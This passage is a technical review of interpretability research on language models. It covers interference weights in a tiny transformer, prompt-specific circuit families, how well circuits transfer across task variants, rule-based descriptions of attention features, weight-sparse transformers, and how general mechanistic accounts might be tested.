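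The note also describes a problem for methods that split weights into a sum of parts. Suppose a network has to double two features and stores them as opposite directions along a single dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both, but two separate doubling circuits would add up to a weight of 4. This could be treated as one shared mechanism, but in more complicated cases the features share a weight only partly. The group asks readers to have low confidence in all of these claims.

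Attribution graphs largely avoid interference weights, because most features are off on any one prompt and their connections then have no effect. According to Olah and colleagues, this was the main reason for studying graphs of single prompts. A general account has to deal with these weights directly.

### Interference in a trained language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a real one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features on its MLP layer and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and possible next tokens, including the weights that determine attention. There are about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters. Together with the transcoder's error, these weights reproduce the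 model's output exactly.

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict that "E" follows "IN". But the largest virtual weight connecting "IN" directly to a next token is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. A badly learned dictionary can't have caused this, because both ends of the connection are tokens.

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when they remove it. For a weight $w$ from a source with strength $s$ to a next token $j$ with probability $p_j$, these are

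$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1-p_j)\big]$$

$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\!\big(1 - p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big) + s w\,\mathbf{1}\{j \text{ is correct}\}\big]$$

An example with invented numbers shows why a large weight can matter less than a small one. It covers only the positions where the source token occurs, so $s = 1$. The first weight is 2, and it points to a token that is never correct and that other paths keep at a probability of 0.1%. Its effectiveness is about 0.002, and its helpfulness is −0.0009, so it does slight harm. The second weight is 1, and it points to a token that has a probability of 30% and is correct 30% of the time. Its effectiveness is 0.105, about 50 times as high, and its helpfulness is 0.09.

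In the real model, the weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from "IN", and it was harmful. When the group ranked the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped out of the top and "E" rose to second place. Almost all of the most effective weights in the model were helpful. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed, so ranking by effectiveness could not separate them.

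The group then removed the least effective weights first and measured the loss on new text, which was 3.38 for the full model:

| Share of virtual weights kept | Number kept | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |
| 1% | 3.3 million | severe |

Most of the connections are therefore dispensable, but a description of this tiny model still needs tens of millions of them. A better ranking probably wouldn't lower that number much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 48% were helpful on average, though many of them only slightly. The group estimates that the most helpful 2.4% provide 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million weights, almost three times the number of parameters in the model. Turner and colleagues suspect that the choice of units is the cause, and that a description using units other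 than tokens and transcoder features might need far fewer connections.

Removing interference doesn't always make the remaining connections easy to interpret, because a feature's behavior can depend on several of them together. One feature is strongly active only on line breaks, mostly in program code. It depends on attention to earlier code tokens, which excites it on line breaks and other whitespace alike. Strong negative connections from the other whitespace tokens then keep it inactive on those tokens. The feature's largest positive connections come from positions in the text, but they are misleading when viewed alone because a second path through attention cancels most of that input.

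Both scores are averages over text like the training data, so a filtered list of connections holds only on average over such text. If an input does have "utions" after "IN", the discarded weight will affect the model's prediction, but the filtered list won't show it. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. They think it likely that alignment work can mostly ignore interference weights, but they aren't fully convinced. Leaving these weights out seems risky for an account that is supposed to hold on any input.

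### One task, several circuits

Another way to get a general account is to look for what the graphs of single prompts share. This would be easy if a model used the same circuit for every prompt of the same kind. Researchers have often assumed that it does, and have averaged over many prompts to find a single circuit for a task.

In one standard task, a model must name the indirect object of a sentence. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", it should answer "Mary". *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, February 2026) reported that GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma 2 have no single circuit for this task. Circuits differed from prompt to prompt but fell into families, and the paper proposed using one representative circuit for each family.

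A later version, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026), explains the method and the families in more detail. When an attention head attends from one token to another, the method splits the matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ into pairs of directions and finds which earlier components write along them. It then removes those components' contributions along these directions, the most important first, until the head stops attending to that token. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the attention. Repeating this for the earlier heads gives a circuit, and the procedure needs only one run of the model.

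The families differ between models. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by whether the recipient is named first or second in the opening clause, and the rest of the wording hardly matters. In Pythia 160M, they form many smaller groups based on the wording.

Franco and colleagues traced the split in GPT-2 to the signals that reach one attention head in layer 9. This head copies the answer to the end of the prompt in both families of prompts. When the receiver comes second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that seems to mean "second item in a parallel pair". When the receiver comes first, that signal would pick out the wrong person, so the head relies on more general signals about repeated or parallel structure. A diagram showing only which components take part would include this head for both families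 but would not show that it uses different signals in each.

These circuits are moderate in size. For this task they have about 85 components and 154 signals per prompt in GPT-2 small, and 87 components and 215 signals in Gemma 2 2B. A language model wrote descriptions of the signals, and these fitted better than chance for 63% of the signals in GPT-2, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma. The method doesn't trace what causes an MLP layer to write a signal, so every circuit omits part of the computation.

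### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Two graphs can look different even when the model does the same thing on both prompts. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested for this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026), using a task in which only the choice of words varied. The model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten more words and the first five again, and then has to predict the sixth. They drew the words from four bands, from rare to common, and from a mixture of all four. For each of these five conditions, they searched for a circuit three times in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

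In the largest model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits shared on average 38.5% of their combined edges if they came from the same band and 36.6% if they came from different bands. The difference is statistically reliable. To test whether it reflects special circuits for rare words, the group took the edges that all conditions shared and added those found in only one band's circuit. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the circuits' performance, except in the smallest model, which was bad at the task.

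Repeating the search for the same band gave different edges. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits from one band, yet each circuit worked about as well on the others' test data as on its own. Several routes through the network seem able to perform the task, and small chance differences determine which ones the search keeps. The group also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the same tests did detect two mechanisms in those models.

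In the largest model, however, circuits found with rarer words were right 92% of the time on more common words, while circuits found with more common words were right only 72% of the time on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which keep more edges.

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks and tested whether a circuit from one variant still worked on another. The variants differed in more than their words, for example in the number of people or the use of active or passive sentences. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one direction and 7 in neither. In one model, a circuit for retrieving the first item in a list scored 0.93 on that position and 0.27 on the eighth, where 1 means that the circuit alone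 matches the full model. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a model's method of retrieval depends on where the answer is in the list.

A circuit that works on a whole dataset may also combine several mechanisms, which can't be seen from its scores alone. Rai and colleagues found such a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B by mixing addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. The circuit from addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, worse than no circuit at all, and the circuit from the boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 28% were in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit.

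These studies are compatible because copying a rare word requires the same steps as copying a common one, whereas a different sentence structure can change which cues identify the answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues rightly object that the work on naming the indirect object didn't test whether the families' circuits transfer. Rai and colleagues partly address this objection. In GPT-2 small, none of their seven pairs for that task transferred in both directions. However, they estimated noise by resampling the test prompts, which doesn't account for variation between repeated searches. Their transfer tests also use edges between whole components, so they can't detect whether a head receives different signals in different families, which is what the GPT-2 result was about.

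### Attempts at general descriptions

Researchers have tried to write descriptions of parts of a model that cover many prompts at once. The 2024 transcoder studies of GPT-2 small were early examples, but they still needed texts to show which heads and connections mattered. One of their tasks was the greater-than task, in which the model completes a range of years such as "from 1737 to 17". Franco and colleagues later found an average of 45 components and 81 signals per prompt for this task in the same model.

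*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (October 2025) tries to describe features with explicit rules instead of by inspecting examples. A skip-gram rule might make "English" more likely when a Canadian city appears somewhere before "speaks". An absence rule could suppress "English" if the city is Montreal. Counting rules depend on how often something occurs. For example, one feature in GPT-2 small is more active when the word "games" has appeared several times.

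The paper reports that around 100 skip-gram rules per feature describe most features of GPT-2's attention heads well, with worse results in later layers. At that rate, describing 100 features in each of the model's 144 heads would take about 1.4 million rules. The test was also fairly easy, since the rules only had to distinguish the texts that activated a feature most from texts that didn't activate it.

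Absence rules show why it is hard to generalize from examples. One feature responds to "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, but "twitter" in the text suppresses it by drawing attention away. A graph for an ordinary web address would not show this suppression. Such exceptions seem to be common, although the paper's estimates range from over a quarter of the features to a majority. When the researchers added distracting words to the start of texts, the features became less active.

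A more radical approach is to train a model that is easier to describe. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well.

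One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another distinguishes the two kinds. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text. The main parts of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. The other 32 might matter on other texts, but they are few enough for someone to check.

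Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text to measure how deeply the list is nested, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. The researchers realized that this method should fail on long lists. In an example with invented numbers, the threshold is 0.15. In a text of 10 tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the model answers correctly. In a text of 40 tokens, two open brackets give only 0.05, so the model should wrongly close the list with one bracket. The full model did fail on longer lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

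This is the best example so far of a general mechanism that predicts behaviour on new inputs. But the sparse models are very inefficient to train, and the group had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. Interpreting each circuit took a researcher about a day, and the group chose circuits that looked simple. According to Turner and colleagues, a replication by Drori found that circuits in weight-sparse models can be small and readable without reflecting what the model computes.

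Other work uses a model's own MLP neurons as the units, which avoids training a dictionary or a new model. Franco and colleagues cite research showing that the neurons are sparse enough for circuit tracing. *ADAG*, the system mentioned earlier for describing attribution graphs, also uses neurons. Using neurons avoids the dictionary's errors, but the influence of one neuron on another still comes from derivatives that hold for one prompt, so these circuits are no more general than other attribution graphs.

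So far, the short descriptions cover one task and the broad ones are very long:

| Description | Scope | Accuracy | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered virtual weights | All of a one-layer model, on text like its training data | Loss rises by 0.01 | 99 million connections |
| Attention rules | Sampled features of every head in GPT-2 small | Good in early layers, worse in later ones | About 100 rules per feature |
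| Closing a string | One task in a weight-sparse model | Nearly perfect on the task | 12 nodes, 9 edges |
| Counting brackets | One task in a weight-sparse model | Predicts failures on longer lists | 7 nodes, 4 edges |

### Predicting the next graph

A general mechanism, such as a virtual weight or a rule for an attention head, shows what could happen if certain features were active, while an attribution graph shows what happened on one prompt. Neither is enough to predict the structure of the computation on a new text, which depends on which features the text will activate, where the heads will attend and which of several possible routes will carry the answer. Running the model on the new text would settle this, but it would only produce another graph for a single prompt.

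An account of when each mechanism is used is still missing, though there are small examples. In GPT-2, the order of the names in an indirect-object prompt is enough to predict which family the prompt belongs to. The description of the bracket circuit goes further by including the condition under which the circuit will fail.

To close the gap, researchers would have to write down such an account for a whole model, or at least for a broad range of texts, before choosing the test prompts. Using only the account and the text of each prompt, they would predict which features will matter, how those features will connect, what the model will answer, and how removing a particular connection will change the answer. They would then run the model to check their predictions. The prompts should include kinds of text that were not used to build the account, such as new sentence structures, longer lists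 and invented words.

To pass the test, an account should make better predictions than copying the graph of the most similar known prompt would, since otherwise it is only a catalogue of examples. The score should depend mainly on the predicted effects rather than on matching edges, because different sets of edges can produce the same effects. The account also has to be much shorter than the model, or the file of weights would pass. The one-layer model of Turner and colleagues would be a sensible place to try this, since its virtual weights already reproduce everything the model does and only a shorter description is missing.
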